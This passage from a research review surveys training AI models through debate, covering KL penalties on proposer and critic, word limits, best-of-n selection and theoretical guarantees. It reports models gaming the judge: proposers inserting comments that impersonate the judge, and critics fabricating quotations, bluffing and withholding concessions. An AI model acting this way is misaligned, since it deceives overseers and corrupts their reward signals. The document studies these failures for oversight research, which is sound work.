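Kenton and colleagues instructed some proposers to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. These proposers' accuracy began much lower than usual, but training raised it to a similar peak. By the end, they were solving the problems instead, probably because that was the easier way to win.

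Instructions to the critic also lost their effect during training, and critics told to confirm correct solutions ended up nitpicking like those told to attack. Critics given the confirming prompt were told that they were honest brokers and that misleading the judge would be a failure in the role. Those given the attacking prompt were told that if they found no error, they should point the judge to the part that most needed checking and not suggest that the solution was right. Critics often conceded early in training but rarely later. Only one of the four main debate runs used the attacking prompt, and the comparison comes from reading transcripts. It is good evidence that the confirming prompt lost its effect, but weaker evidence that the two kinds of critic ended up exactly alike.

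Training did not remove every kind of misleading behaviour. Kenton and colleagues also tried a weaker judge, which couldn't reason before answering and had to keep its response under fifty words. They told some critics to argue for whichever verdict was wrong. These critics kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing them. Critics with the ordinary prompt also made up quotations in front of this judge, so the reward probably explains more of the fabrication than the prompt does. Still, the judge was less accurate when the critic had the misleading prompt. (The proposer's accuracy improved about as much either way.)

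In 2026, Brown, Kirch and colleagues fine-tuned a critic to show the unwanted behaviour. They asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to accept health claims uncritically, collected its responses, and trained the model on them without the instruction. The critic then deferred on health questions but judged other topics normally. They next trained it against a frozen proposer that lied on half of a set of multiple-choice questions. They used only questions the critic could answer correctly by itself, so when it accepted a lie, it wasn't for lack of knowledge.

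Even when the judge always penalized deference, the critic lost the habit slowly. It caught 8% of health lies at the start and about 74% after 6,380 training steps. A control critic that had not been trained to defer levelled off near 90% much earlier. The deferential critic was still improving at the end, with last three measurements of about 58%, 64% and 74%, though each came from only about 54 questions. The gap between the two critics was larger with judges that penalized deference only some of the time.

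Training can remove a trained behaviour faster than a prompted one. In a second experiment, Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer every question wrongly and then trained it through debate. Without further instructions, the model recovered quickly on all topics. When a prompt also told it to keep giving a fixed answer on health questions, it recovered much more slowly on those questions.

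A better explanation is the share of training that contradicts the habit. Kenton and colleagues' instruction to answer wrongly applied to every problem, so every problem was a chance to learn to ignore it. In the second experiment by Brown and colleagues, health questions made up about 14% of the training data, and while the prompt was in place, progress on other topics hardly carried over to health. When they raised the share to half, health and other questions improved at the same rate. The deferential critic's habit was also limited to health, which may be part of why it lasted.

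How often the model already does the right thing matters too. The deferential critic initially caught only one health lie in twelve, so training had few successes to reinforce. Kenton and colleagues' proposers were told to solve the problem correctly in private before planting an error, which made the right answer readily available. In a companion post on why unwanted behaviour survives training, Brown, Kirch and colleagues note that a model that never departs from a behaviour can't be rewarded for doing so.

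Neither set of experiments varied the reference in a KL penalty, and a reference works differently from a prompt or a starting point. Enough training can erase the influence of the starting weights, but a reference still affects where training ends. Suppose the deferential critic had been the reference in a penalty with weight 0.29. Under the perfect judge, catching a lie earns 1 and deferring earns 0, so by the best-response formula the critic would end up catching about 73% of lies, however long it trained. With a judge that penalized deference one time in ten, it would end up catching 11%. The companion post likewise predicts that a stronger KL penalty would preserve any behaviour that was there at the start.

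If the penalty compares the trained model with the original model under the same prompt, that prompt can become part of the reference. A developer could also use two prompts, telling B to attack but computing the reference probabilities under honest-broker instructions. With a large β, B would then stay close to the honest broker. Without a penalty, or with a very small one, B would probably end up like the critics that Kenton and colleagues trained.

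### An honest critic or an adversarial one

The main reason to give both debaters an honest reference is that A's reward is the judge's verdict. If B misleads the judge, A loses debates in which it was right, and training pushes A away from good answers. An honest critic can also concede, which gives the judge information that a critic who always attacks can't provide.

A misleading reference for B may also harm A directly if the two share a network, as they did in Kenton and colleagues' experiments. Paulus and colleagues kept their attacker and defender separate because, they argued, a model that can write attacks when prompted will be unsafe as a defender. But in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one network in both roles, with one reference model, and it became more robust than models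 trained only to defend against a fixed set of attacks.

In a post about their work, Kenton and colleagues argue for an adversarial critic, which they compare to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty. Developers keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the critic's text, so a critic that lies is acceptable as long as the proposer's answers improve. An honest critic might miss a subtle error because it gave the solution the benefit of the doubt.

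Attack-and-defence training provides some support for this. When Paulus and colleagues trained the attacker only to follow the required format, not to attack better, the defender gave harmful responses to 16.6% of the prompts in one safety test, compared with 8.5% when the attacker was fully trained. The gap was smaller on two other tests but in the same direction. These results show that an improving opponent helps the defender, but they don't show the value of any particular reference, and the game isn't zero-sum.

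The critics in Kenton and colleagues' study often fell short of the lawyer ideal. They used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge find a catastrophic flaw. The developers acknowledge that their word limit may have kept out some substantive criticism. The critic also had the advantage of reading the solution before attacking it.

Whether a misleading B helps A depends mostly on whether A has an honest answer to what B does. A has one for the trick in the worked game, so practice against it helps. But an adversary that is too effective leaves A almost as anchored as a heavy penalty would. Suppose B finds a judge exploit that leaves A with a 10% chance of winning whatever A writes, and uses it in 90% of debates. Only the remaining 10% of debates can reward A for a better answer, which for A is equivalent to multiplying α by ten. If one answer normally wins 40 percentage points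 more often than another, training at α = 0.1 would multiply its odds relative to the other by 55 without the exploit, but by only 1.5 with it.

This favours a B whose reference includes misleading arguments that A can expose, such as a distorted summary of A's position, but not arguments that succeed by overwhelming the judge. A also needs a chance to expose the misleading arguments, either in a later turn or by anticipating them in its first answer.

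A developer who has one honest model and one misleading model could use both as references for B. If B's reference gives each text the average of its probabilities under the two models, B can imitate either one with a KL divergence of at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, a penalty of 0.07 of a win at β = 0.1. B would then imitate whichever model won more debates, so with a weak judge the honest half of the reference would have little effect. To keep honest criticism in A's training, the developer would have to assign the honest reference to some debates and the misleading one to others, with β large enough to keep B close to the assigned reference.

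## Experiments with unequally constrained debaters

No published study appears to have varied the two KL weights separately in a language-model debate, and some training methods don't use a KL penalty. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), which prepares reasoning models for cooperative debates, sets the KL coefficient to zero in every experiment. Its algorithm discourages any single update from lowering a token's probability by more than 20% or raising it by more than 28%. This slows the model's changes but doesn't hold it near its starting point, because small changes can add up over thousands of updates.

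Researchers have instead varied how much the critic may write, how many attempts each debater gets, and how selectively each debater chooses among its options. In these experiments, debater A is the proposer and debater B is the critic. The researchers did not give A a reference model fine-tuned for honesty, so the main measure of success is whether A's answer is correct.

### Converting sampling limits into KL divergence

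In best-of-n sampling, a debater draws n arguments from its reference and submits the one with the highest score. Rank everything the reference might write from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so that a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of n draws then has rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Its KL divergence from a single draw is the average logarithm of that density:

KL = ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n

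The last step holds because ln u averages −1/n under this density. Ties between arguments can only lower the result, so the formula is an upper limit.

A debater can also choose at random from the top fraction f of its options. This multiplies the probability of each of those options by 1/f, so the KL divergence is ln(1/f).

| Selection rule | KL from the reference (nats) | Largest increase in any argument's probability |
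|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 0.19 | 2 times |
| Best of 10 | 1.40 | 10 times |
| Best of 20 | 2.05 | 20 times |
| Best of 100 | 3.62 | 100 times |
| Random choice from the top 10% | 2.30 | 10 times |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 4.61 | 100 times |

These figures translate roughly into penalty weights. If the win rates of B's possible critiques range evenly from 0 to 1, a KL penalty with β ≈ 0.09 lets B move 1.40 nats, as far as best-of-10 does, and B wins about 91% of debates under either rule.

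The two rules have very different effects on rare arguments. In the earlier example, B's reference used a judge exploit once in 10,000 critiques. Best-of-10 raises that to about once in 1,000, whereas a penalty weight of 0.09 raises it to 37%. An experiment with best-of-10 critics can therefore miss an exploit that would become common under a moderate KL penalty.

Word limits don't convert in the same way. If B's reference stays under 100 words in one critique out of five, a B that always stays under 100 words must have a KL divergence of at least ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats from its reference. But the word limit puts no upper bound on the divergence, because B can write anything in those 100 words.

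### A critic with a word limit

Kenton and colleagues used a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model for both debaters and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge model solves 67% of the validation problems on its own. The proposer does slightly worse before training but soon overtakes the judge. For comparison, they trained a proposer with the same judge and no critic, and another whose reward came from the true answers.

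| Training method | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The 2-point gain is based on four debate runs and three runs without a critic, and the figure for true answers is based on a single run. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

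More importantly, without a critic, accuracy fell after the peak while the judge's approval kept rising. The proposer learned to insert comments into its solutions impersonating the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In debate, accuracy stayed near its peak and the proposer did not develop this habit, although it still took mathematical shortcuts. This stability is valuable because a developer without the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked. Kenton and colleagues can't fully explain why the critic keeps the judge reliable.

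The debate runs had critic limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and all reached similar peaks. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable. With no limit, the critic won almost every debate, and Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed. The threshold for collapse must therefore lie above 150 words, but they tested no higher limits.

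A stable win rate during training can be misleading, because both debaters may be improving at the same pace. To check for this in the run with a 100-word limit, Kenton and colleagues paired each debater with opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. The proposer improved against a fixed critic until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic improved against a fixed proposer until about 25%. After those points, neither made consistent progress, and their strategies did not clearly cycle.

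One would expect this near an equilibrium, but it is weak evidence about A's guaranteed win rate because all the opponents came from the same run and had the same word limit. A test like the attacks on KataGo would freeze the proposer and train a new critic without the word limit against it.

The critic's early plateau doesn't seem to come from a lack of mathematical ability. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained the critic with true labels. The critic learned to classify solutions fairly well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's feedback may have been too noisy, or the judge too hard to persuade.

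Some experiments loosened the constraint on A by letting it answer the critique. This helped with the weaker judge, which could not reason before answering. Accuracy held up best when A had a rebuttal, less well when B had the last word, and worst without a critic. Proposer accuracy was nearly the same with the weaker judge and a rebuttal as with the standard judge and no rebuttal.

The standard judge gained nothing from rebuttals in preliminary tests. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also found that rebuttals neither improved nor worsened verdicts in debates between untrained models, and that most of the benefit came from the critic's opening stance. Rebuttals may matter mainly when training has taught B to bluff and the judge can't detect it. Both conditions held with the weaker judge, whose critics routinely fabricated quotations.

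### A critic with more room to write

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with concurrent training runs in which Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, played both debaters. The problems came from the harder levels of the MATH dataset, and the judge was either the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B or the same Qwen model. Debaters could write up to 768 tokens, or very roughly 575 words, in each piece of text. The critic's limit was therefore almost four times the loosest one in the Gemini experiments, though the proposer had the same limit.

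The Qwen critics learned to attack every proposal in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it contained an error. They described complete solutions as incomplete and as falling short of a proof. In four-turn debates, where the critic spoke last, it learned to call the proposal correct in its first critique and denounce it in its final one, when the proposer could no longer respond.

In four-turn debates with the Llama judge, the judge's verdicts quickly became less accurate after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more correct proposals. The same happened more gradually with the stronger judge. The accuracy of A's proposals still kept rising with both judges.

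With the Llama judge, debate produced more accurate proposals than training without a critic, but less accurate ones than training on true answers. With the Qwen judge, the methods' results were too close to tell apart. The comparison between methods is weak because the published curves come from a single random seed and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into those for training without a critic. There is stronger evidence that proposals became more accurate while the judge became less accurate, since this also happened in other runs.

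Kenton and colleagues point out that this Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, and that the 768-token limit on reasoning artificially weakened it. Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore come from the model learning to solve familiar problems in fewer tokens, which would be easier than learning new mathematics under a hostile critic.

The Qwen team blamed the spurious attacks on the rules of the game, under which the critic gains only when the judge rejects the proposal and always has the last word. They suggested penalizing the critic heavily when the proposer can show that an attack is spurious, or having both debaters write their final statements at the same time. Either rule would constrain the critic without limiting the length of its critiques, although the penalty needs a reliable way to identify spurious attacks.

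### Optimizing the proposer and critic separately

The language-model experiment closest to varying α and β independently comes from Arcadia Alignment, a research group that published its first results on debate in 2026. For each question, the group generated 50 proposals, 50 critiques of each proposal and, in some debates, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge scored every combination. Without training the debaters, the group used these scores to calculate what would happen if each debater chose the best of a given number of attempts.

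The calculation works backwards, starting with the critic. For each proposal, the critic selects, out of m critiques, the one that leaves the proposer with the lowest score. The proposal's value is its average score against such a critic. The proposer then submits the proposal with the highest value out of n. Because n and m are independent, Arcadia Alignment could map A's accuracy over a grid of strengths.

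The main debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning turned off, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, which answered in one word. The 28 questions were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and formal proofs in the Lean language. There were so few questions because a full debate with rebuttals needed about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500 per question.

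Without a critic, selecting proposals by the judge's score raised accuracy on ARC-AGI by about 20 percentage points but lowered it on LiveCodeBench. Adding a critic that submitted its first attempt removed the decline on LiveCodeBench. Increasing the critic's selection to best-of-10 gave B 1.40 nats of extra freedom but made almost no difference to A's answers in any of the three domains.

Rebuttals raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI and lowered it on the Lean proofs. Debate also beat a proposer with a comparable number of extra thinking tokens on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI, but not on Lean. With rebuttals on LiveCodeBench, a stronger critic seemed to help slightly when the proposer was also selecting strongly, but the confidence intervals were too wide to establish an effect. Stronger selection makes the result depend on fewer of the sampled texts, so estimates are noisiest in the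 part of the grid where a stronger critic would matter most.

The effect varied by question, which the average does not show. On five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, selecting stronger critiques improved accuracy because those critiques were better at identifying a specific input on which a wrong program failed. On another question, no critique identified such an input, and stronger selection reduced accuracy.

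One published example shows how easily a judge can reach the right verdict for a faulty reason. A program used a formula for the expected number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a branching tree. For a tree with two branches of length one, the formula gives 6. After a weak critique that put the correct value at 6 and treated the formula's match as a coincidence, the proposer had a 59% chance of winning. After a strong critique that put the correct value at 4, the proposer had no chance.

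The correct value is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first endpoint and then makes, on average, two round trips of two steps each. Both the formula and the critique that defeated it were wrong. Selecting critiques by the judge's score rewarded a definite counterexample, in this case despite its incorrect arithmetic.

### Why frozen critics seem to help in one study and not another

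Arcadia Alignment found that most of the benefit of debate came from an unoptimized critic. Kenton and colleagues found that proposers trained against frozen critics did about as well as proposers with no critic, or worse, and concluded that the critic must be trained too. They based this on preliminary runs and give no figures, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks, and several differences between the experiments could explain it.

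The proposer underwent much less optimization in the best-of-n experiments. Best-of-10 can make a bad argument at most ten times as common, but thousands of training steps can make a behavior common even if the reference almost never shows it. A frozen critic can't adapt when the proposer discovers what the critic overlooks. Arcadia Alignment suggests that optimizing the critic may start to help only once the proposer has learned to exploit an unoptimized critic.

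Training also lets a debater apply a trick learned on one question to others, which best-of-n selection within each question can't do. When Kenton and colleagues cut their training data to a fifth, the skill of convincing the judge still carried over to new problems better than the skill of solving them. They suggest that a judge's errors are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. A proposer could therefore learn a general method for getting past a frozen critic from relatively few examples.

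Averaging is another likely cause. Arcadia Alignment's calculation averages over 50 critiques of each proposal, even for the unoptimized critic. The training method of Kenton and colleagues uses one critique per proposal, and all eight judge votes concern that critique. If the critique is poor, the proposal's reward is misleading however many times the judge votes.

A follow-up posted with Arcadia Alignment's results tested this by using the same number of critiques in two ways. Averaging the judge's score over more critiques had a large effect on accuracy, while selecting the most damaging critique had almost none, except in LiveCodeBench debates with rebuttals. So a developer might get some of the benefit of a trained critic by sampling several critiques of each proposal from a frozen one, though no published training run seems to have tried this.

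The critics' abilities may also have differed. As noted earlier, debates between untrained models helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much stronger than the judges it faced, but the frozen critics in the Gemini experiments may not have had the same advantage over a judge that could solve two thirds of the problems itself.

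Evidence from outside debate suggests that training a critic helps when it can't win by deception. In *RLAC*, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a text generator together with a critic and found that the trained critic worked better than a fixed one, for both factual accuracy and code. The critic names one specific, probable error in the output, such as a test case that a program will fail. An external validator then checks whether the error is real, and the critic earns a reward only if it is.

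In debate, the critic's reward depends on the judge, so optimization makes it better at both finding errors and bluffing. If these have opposite effects on A's accuracy, a stronger critic could help on some questions and hurt on others while making little difference on average, much as it did on LiveCodeBench.

### Debates about images

A 2026 image-classification experiment, which updated one from the original debate paper by Irving and colleagues, also set each debater's strength separately. Its game was small enough to calculate exactly. The researchers divided each image into 36 cells, and a small neural network judged the image from four of them. This judge was trained on randomly chosen cells and then kept fixed.

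Debater A names the class of the image, then A and debater B choose which cells to show. In the two-turn version, A reveals two cells and B reveals two more. A tries to maximize the probability that the judge assigns to A's class, and B tries to minimize it. To weaken a debater, the researchers had it choose at random from its k best available moves, so it plays optimally when k = 1 and randomly at the largest k.

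The KL limit applied only to the choice of cells, with random choice as the reference. A started with 630 possible pairs of cells, so optimal play was ln 630 ≈ 6.4 nats from random play. B chose from the remaining 561 pairs, so its optimal play was 6.3 nats from random. A always named the class it expected to score best.

Strengthening B made A's answers slightly more accurate on all six sets of images in the two-turn game, and on five of the six when the debaters alternated over four turns. But it made the judge's classifications less accurate, because the judge saw only the four cells and not A's answer, and B's misleading choices made that evidence worse. Strengthening A made the judge more accurate.

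The following percentages are for debaters at full strength. For a whitened set, the researchers transformed the images to remove simple statistical differences between classes, which makes the judge's task harder. The first column gives the accuracy of averaging the judge's predictions over every possible choice of four cells, with no strategic selection.

| Images | Average over all choices | A chooses all four cells | A's answer in two-turn debate | Judge's classification in two-turn debate |
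|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 93.5 | 90.4 | 95.3 | 88.8 |
| MNIST, whitened | 94.7 | 72.0 | 93.0 | 72.8 |
| FashionMNIST | 79.4 | 72.6 | 79.5 | 76.2 |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 72.5 | 50.6 | 73.3 | 62.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.1 | 40.9 | 47.8 | 42.4 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 44.4 | 31.5 | 40.3 | 32.2 |

When A chooses all the cells, it finds rare combinations that mislead the judge, and its answers are up to 23 points less accurate than the simple average. Debate prevents most of this loss but rarely improves on the average by much. With each method at its best strength and the debaters equally strong, debate's answers are 0.4 to 2.9 points more accurate than those of A alone.

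Part of debate's advantage at full strength probably comes from A controlling less of the evidence. When A chooses all four cells, it selects from 58,905 combinations and can move 11.0 nats from random choice, compared with 6.4 nats in a two-turn debate. Even a B that played at random would choose two of the four cells. Since strengthening B had only a small further effect on A's answers, the opponent's presence probably matters more than its skill, as it did in the best-of-n experiments.

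The researchers also trained judges on the debates themselves. When these judges could see A's answer, no version of debate clearly beat letting A choose all the evidence. On MNIST, A's answers were 94.4% accurate without an opponent and between 93.3% and 94.1% accurate in two-turn debates. So in this game, B helps mainly because A can exploit weaknesses in a judge that wasn't trained on debates. That may not hold for text, where a critic can also do reasoning that the judge can't.

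### Which debater to constrain

Anchoring A tightly would have removed most of the benefit in the best-of-n experiments. The critic only affects which attempt the proposer selects, so if the proposer always submits its first attempt, the critic can't change its accuracy. Choosing from ten attempts moves A at most 1.40 nats, and Arcadia Alignment reports that it raises accuracy by 20% to 40%. Without a critic, choosing among attempts can hurt, as the LiveCodeBench results show. These experiments therefore support a fairly loose constraint on A when A faces an opponent.

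The evidence for constraining B is that it learns to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, the Gemini critic ruined the proposer's training. But nothing suggests that B needs to stay close to its reference in every respect. With the limit, the critic still moved far from its original behaviour, from conceding often to conceding rarely, and the proposer's answers improved.

A word limit can exclude useful criticism. A KL penalty would let B write at length, though it could suppress an unusual but correct objection while still allowing arguments that exploit the judge. No published comparison shows which constraint preserves more of the useful criticism.

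*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* recommends updating the critic more often than the proposer, which would favour B instead. The Gemini critic dominated without the extra updates when it could write at any length, and the extra updates would probably have made it dominate sooner. The recommendation makes more sense if the rules already stop B from winning with bluster.

One way to do that, the same paper suggests, is to have both debaters read an argument step by step and state whether each claim seems true, so that the developer can compare the probabilities they assign. A critic would then have to say which claim it disputes. This could make vague attacks harder, although a critic that has learned to bluff could also misreport its probabilities.

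A critic can beat an honest proposer, A, in most debates without corrupting A's answers, because A learns from differences between its answers' win rates. If an attack lowers every answer's win rate by the same amount, the best-response formula gives A the same policy as before. A uniform loss also cancels out in the Qwen training method, which compares each proposal's reward with the average for eight proposals on the same question.

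Suppose α = 0.1 and A can give either a correct answer or a polished wrong one. The last column shows the factor by which training multiplies the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one.

| | Correct answer wins | Wrong answer wins | Change in the odds of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 85% | 90% | × 0.61 |
| Harsh critic that also finds errors | 30% | 10% | × 7.4 |
| Critic that beats nearly everything | 2% | 1% | × 1.1 |
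| Critic that is more damaging to correct answers | 10% | 20% | × 0.37 |

If 80% of A's answers are correct, adding the harsh critic lowers the judge's accuracy from 70% to 42%. Yet training with the critic strongly favours the correct answer, while training without it favours the wrong one. This probably happened in the Qwen debates, where the judge rejected more and more correct proposals while the proposals became more accurate.

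The third row may partly explain what went wrong when the Gemini critic had no word limit. If every proposal has a 1% chance of winning and the judge gives a single verdict on each, all eight proposals in a group will lose 92% of the time, and A then learns nothing from that question. This would explain a failure to improve better than it would explain a collapse in accuracy, so the critic may also have made some wrong answers more likely to win than correct ones, as in the last row. Because both debaters shared one network, training the critic may also have damaged the proposer's skills.

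A developer who wants to know whether B is corrupting A should therefore use questions with known answers and measure the win rates of correct and incorrect answers separately. A's overall win rate and the judge's overall accuracy can both fall even as the gap between the win rates of correct and incorrect answers grows.

How much B's wins matter also depends on how the developer uses the trained debaters. They matter less if the developer keeps only the proposer's first answer. But Kenton and colleagues also mention running full debates after training to catch undesirable behaviour. In those debates, a critic that persuades the judge to reject correct answers would cause false alarms, and A would need to win as well as be right.

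## What unequal constraints do to the guarantees of debate

Theorems about debate offer two kinds of guarantee. Under an every-opponent guarantee, an honest debater wins whatever its opponent does. Under an equilibrium guarantee, debaters are honest once neither can gain much by changing its policy. An every-opponent guarantee still holds if the opponent's KL penalty is removed, but it can fail if the honest debater's own penalty keeps it from playing the winning strategy. An equilibrium guarantee requires both debaters to be near their best responses, so a heavy penalty on either one can break it.

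### Honest strategies that beat every opponent

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves a guarantee that holds against every opponent for tasks that people could check step by step if they had enough time. One example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The proposer works through a plan for the review. At each judgement call, such as whether a study has a clear flaw, it states how likely a human is to say yes. The critic can stop the debate at any step. Human raters then judge that step alone, and the proposer wins if their answers match its stated probability closely enough. If the critic never stops the debate, the proposer's conclusion stands.

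The theorem has three main premises. The honest debater follows the protocol, which requires it to predict human judgements accurately. Small errors in those predictions have only a limited effect on the final answer. And human judgement of a single step counts as the truth. An honest proposer with a true claim then wins at least 60% of debates, and so does an honest critic facing a false claim, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict improves this. With 101 debates, 60% becomes 98%. (The constants in the proof are impractical, since checking one step can take millions of human judgements.)

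Removing the opponent's penalty changes none of these premises, but anchoring the honest debater affects the first. Suppose the honest strategy has a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the trained policy over a whole debate. By Pinsker's inequality, this can lower the win rate by up to 10 points, which is the entire margin above one half. If the win rate falls below one half, repeating the debate lowers it further. A debater that wins 45% of single debates wins only 16% of majority verdicts over 101 debates.

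The damage depends on where the policies differ. An honest critic mainly has to stop the debate at a false step. Suppose its reference policy stops at 1% of false steps, and that stopping nearly always wins while staying silent loses. By the best-response formula, a critic with a penalty weight of 1 would stop at 2.7% of false steps, and a critic with a weight of 0.1 would stop at 99.6%. A moderate anchor does little harm here, as long as the critic sees enough false steps in training to learn from them.

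An opponent with a small penalty weight can still exploit the judge's errors, because it can more easily learn to steer debates towards questions that human judges get wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the effect of such errors as an open problem.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee that holds against every opponent, for arguments that nobody has to write out in full. The proposer splits a claim into subclaims and states which are true. The critic picks one at random, and they repeat the process on it until they reach a subclaim that a human can judge. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers support it, and the proposer reports that two thirds do. If the claim is false, the proposer must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. A critic that picks at random from the papers reported as supporting the claim therefore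 finds a misreported one at least a quarter of the time.

If every level of the argument has the same margin, the critic catches a false claim with probability at least 1/4ᵈ, where d is the number of levels. In general, the probability is at least 1/ρᵈ, where ρ measures how easily errors in the subclaims can overturn the conclusion. The proposer loses immediately if its argument's ρ exceeds an agreed limit. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the critic needs about 4,700 runs to be 99% sure of catching a false claim. An honest proposer wins every run if it can find an argument within the limit and answer all its subclaims.

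The critic has to pick subclaims with the right probabilities, but it doesn't have to know which one is false. If an anchored critic picks obscure papers half as often as it should, a free proposer can confine its false reports to those papers. The critic's guaranteed chance of following the lie then halves at each level, so over five levels it falls by a factor of 32. Developers could avoid this by letting ordinary code make the random choice, since the protocol gives a formula for the probabilities.

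In the five-level example, a true answer may win a single run only 0.1 percentage points more often than a false one. At α = 0.1, this multiplies an anchored proposer's odds of giving the true answer by just 1.01. For a larger effect, developers would have to base the reward on many runs together or make α far smaller.

### Honesty at equilibrium

Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters would be honest at equilibrium. Trained debaters will only come close to optimal play, so near-optimal debaters would have to be honest too. Irving and colleagues admit that this hope is "far from a solid argument."

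"AI Safety via Debate" warns that the debaters must be roughly matched in strength, because a much stronger debater may tell lies that its opponent can't refute. It suggests using the same network for both, which equalizes their abilities but not their constraints. If one side benefits from speaking first or second, it suggests a handicap like the extra points that the second player receives in Go. A fixed bonus could also bring an anchored debater's average score back up, but it would be the same for every reply, so it would give the debater no reason to choose a better one.

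An anchor can sometimes help training stay near an equilibrium. Irving and colleagues worry that debaters who have become honest will forget how to point out lies, and that lying will then start to work again. A penalty for moving away from a reference model that points out lies would slow this forgetting, though it can't preserve a skill the reference model lacks.

Even well-matched debaters can fail when the flaw in an argument is hard to locate. Suppose the proposer claims that a large number is prime. It divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but finding a factor may be infeasible, in which case the critic can't say which interval contains one.

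*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* deals with this by asking the critic only for probabilities. The proposer, A, splits its claim into subclaims, and the critic, B, estimates how likely each is to be true. A picks the subclaim where it thinks B is most wrong and states whether B's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this process on that subclaim until they reach one a human can judge. A gains when it correctly predicts the direction of B's error and loses when it doesn't. If neither debater can locate the flaw, B can spread its doubt over all the subclaims, and A can't reliably show that any of the estimates is wrong.

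The main theorem requires the honest proposer, A, to use a stable argument, one whose conclusion can't change much when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in an earlier definition of stability. If A answers honestly, can solve every subclaim and uses a stable argument, it earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever B does. If A often answers falsely, some B can keep A's average payoff below that amount.

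An honest proposer, A, has a guarantee that holds against every opponent, but an honest critic, B, doesn't. The proof fixes A's policy first and then constructs a B to suit it, using true answers that nobody has during training. If A's policy changes later, a frozen or heavily anchored B may no longer be good enough.

The paper combines the two results into an equilibrium guarantee. A commits to a policy and B responds to it. If both are within ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of their best payoffs, and nearly all questions have stable arguments that A can solve, then A answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε.

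This is a strict condition. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and a target of 90% correct answers, ε is 0.02 and each debater must be within 0.00008 of its best payoff. A KL penalty can lower a debater's payoff by as much as the penalty weight times the divergence of the debater's best policy from its reference. If that divergence is one nat for each debater, the theorem is sure to apply only when α and β are both below 0.00008. Scaling up all the payoffs by the same factor would raise both limits. If either weight exceeds its limit, the theorem no longer rules out dishonesty by A, though A may still be honest.

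B also needs more computation than A. The paper describes the extra amount as small, but in the proof it grows with the inverse square of the payoff tolerance. In this example, that factor alone is over 100 million. Two debaters with equal computation could therefore fail to meet the theorem's conditions even without KL penalties, although the proof may greatly overstate what B needs.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, build a larger argument on an equilibrium guarantee. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, in this case an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It makes four claims:

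- Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium.
- At any such equilibrium, the agent makes few mistakes.
- Further training during use keeps the error rate from rising.
- A few mistakes can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Unequal penalties threaten the claim that training reaches an equilibrium. Part of the proposed evidence is that further training brings diminishing returns. But penalized training also levels off when it reaches the regularized equilibrium, where a debater may still have much to gain in the unpenalized game. Buhl and colleagues also want evidence that the models haven't avoided strategies that would earn high rewards. They are mainly concerned about models that do this deliberately, but a KL penalty can have the same effect without any such intention. Further training during use would preserve the problem if the penalties stayed the same. Buhl and colleagues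 acknowledge that their argument isn't strong with current techniques.

The table shows which premise fails in each case, with A as the proposer.

| Guarantee | A anchored, B free | B anchored, A free |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate, true claims | A may not follow the winning strategy | No premise fails |
| Random choice of subclaims, true claims | A may not follow the winning strategy | No premise fails |
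| Prover-estimator debate | A may be too far from its best policy, so true answers may earn too little | B may be too far from its best reply, so false answers may earn enough |
| Debate safety case | A may have much to gain by changing its policy | B may have much to gain by changing its policy |

In doubly-efficient debate and in the random-choice protocol, the critic is the honest debater when the claim is false. A KL penalty that anchors the critic can therefore break the guarantee, but loosening the proposer's penalty can't.

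Even when all the premises hold, A still has to learn the winning strategy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* points out that a winning strategy may exist that no one can find. An anchored B makes it harder to find, because A can win in training with replies that an unanchored B would beat.

### Trained models that broke the premises

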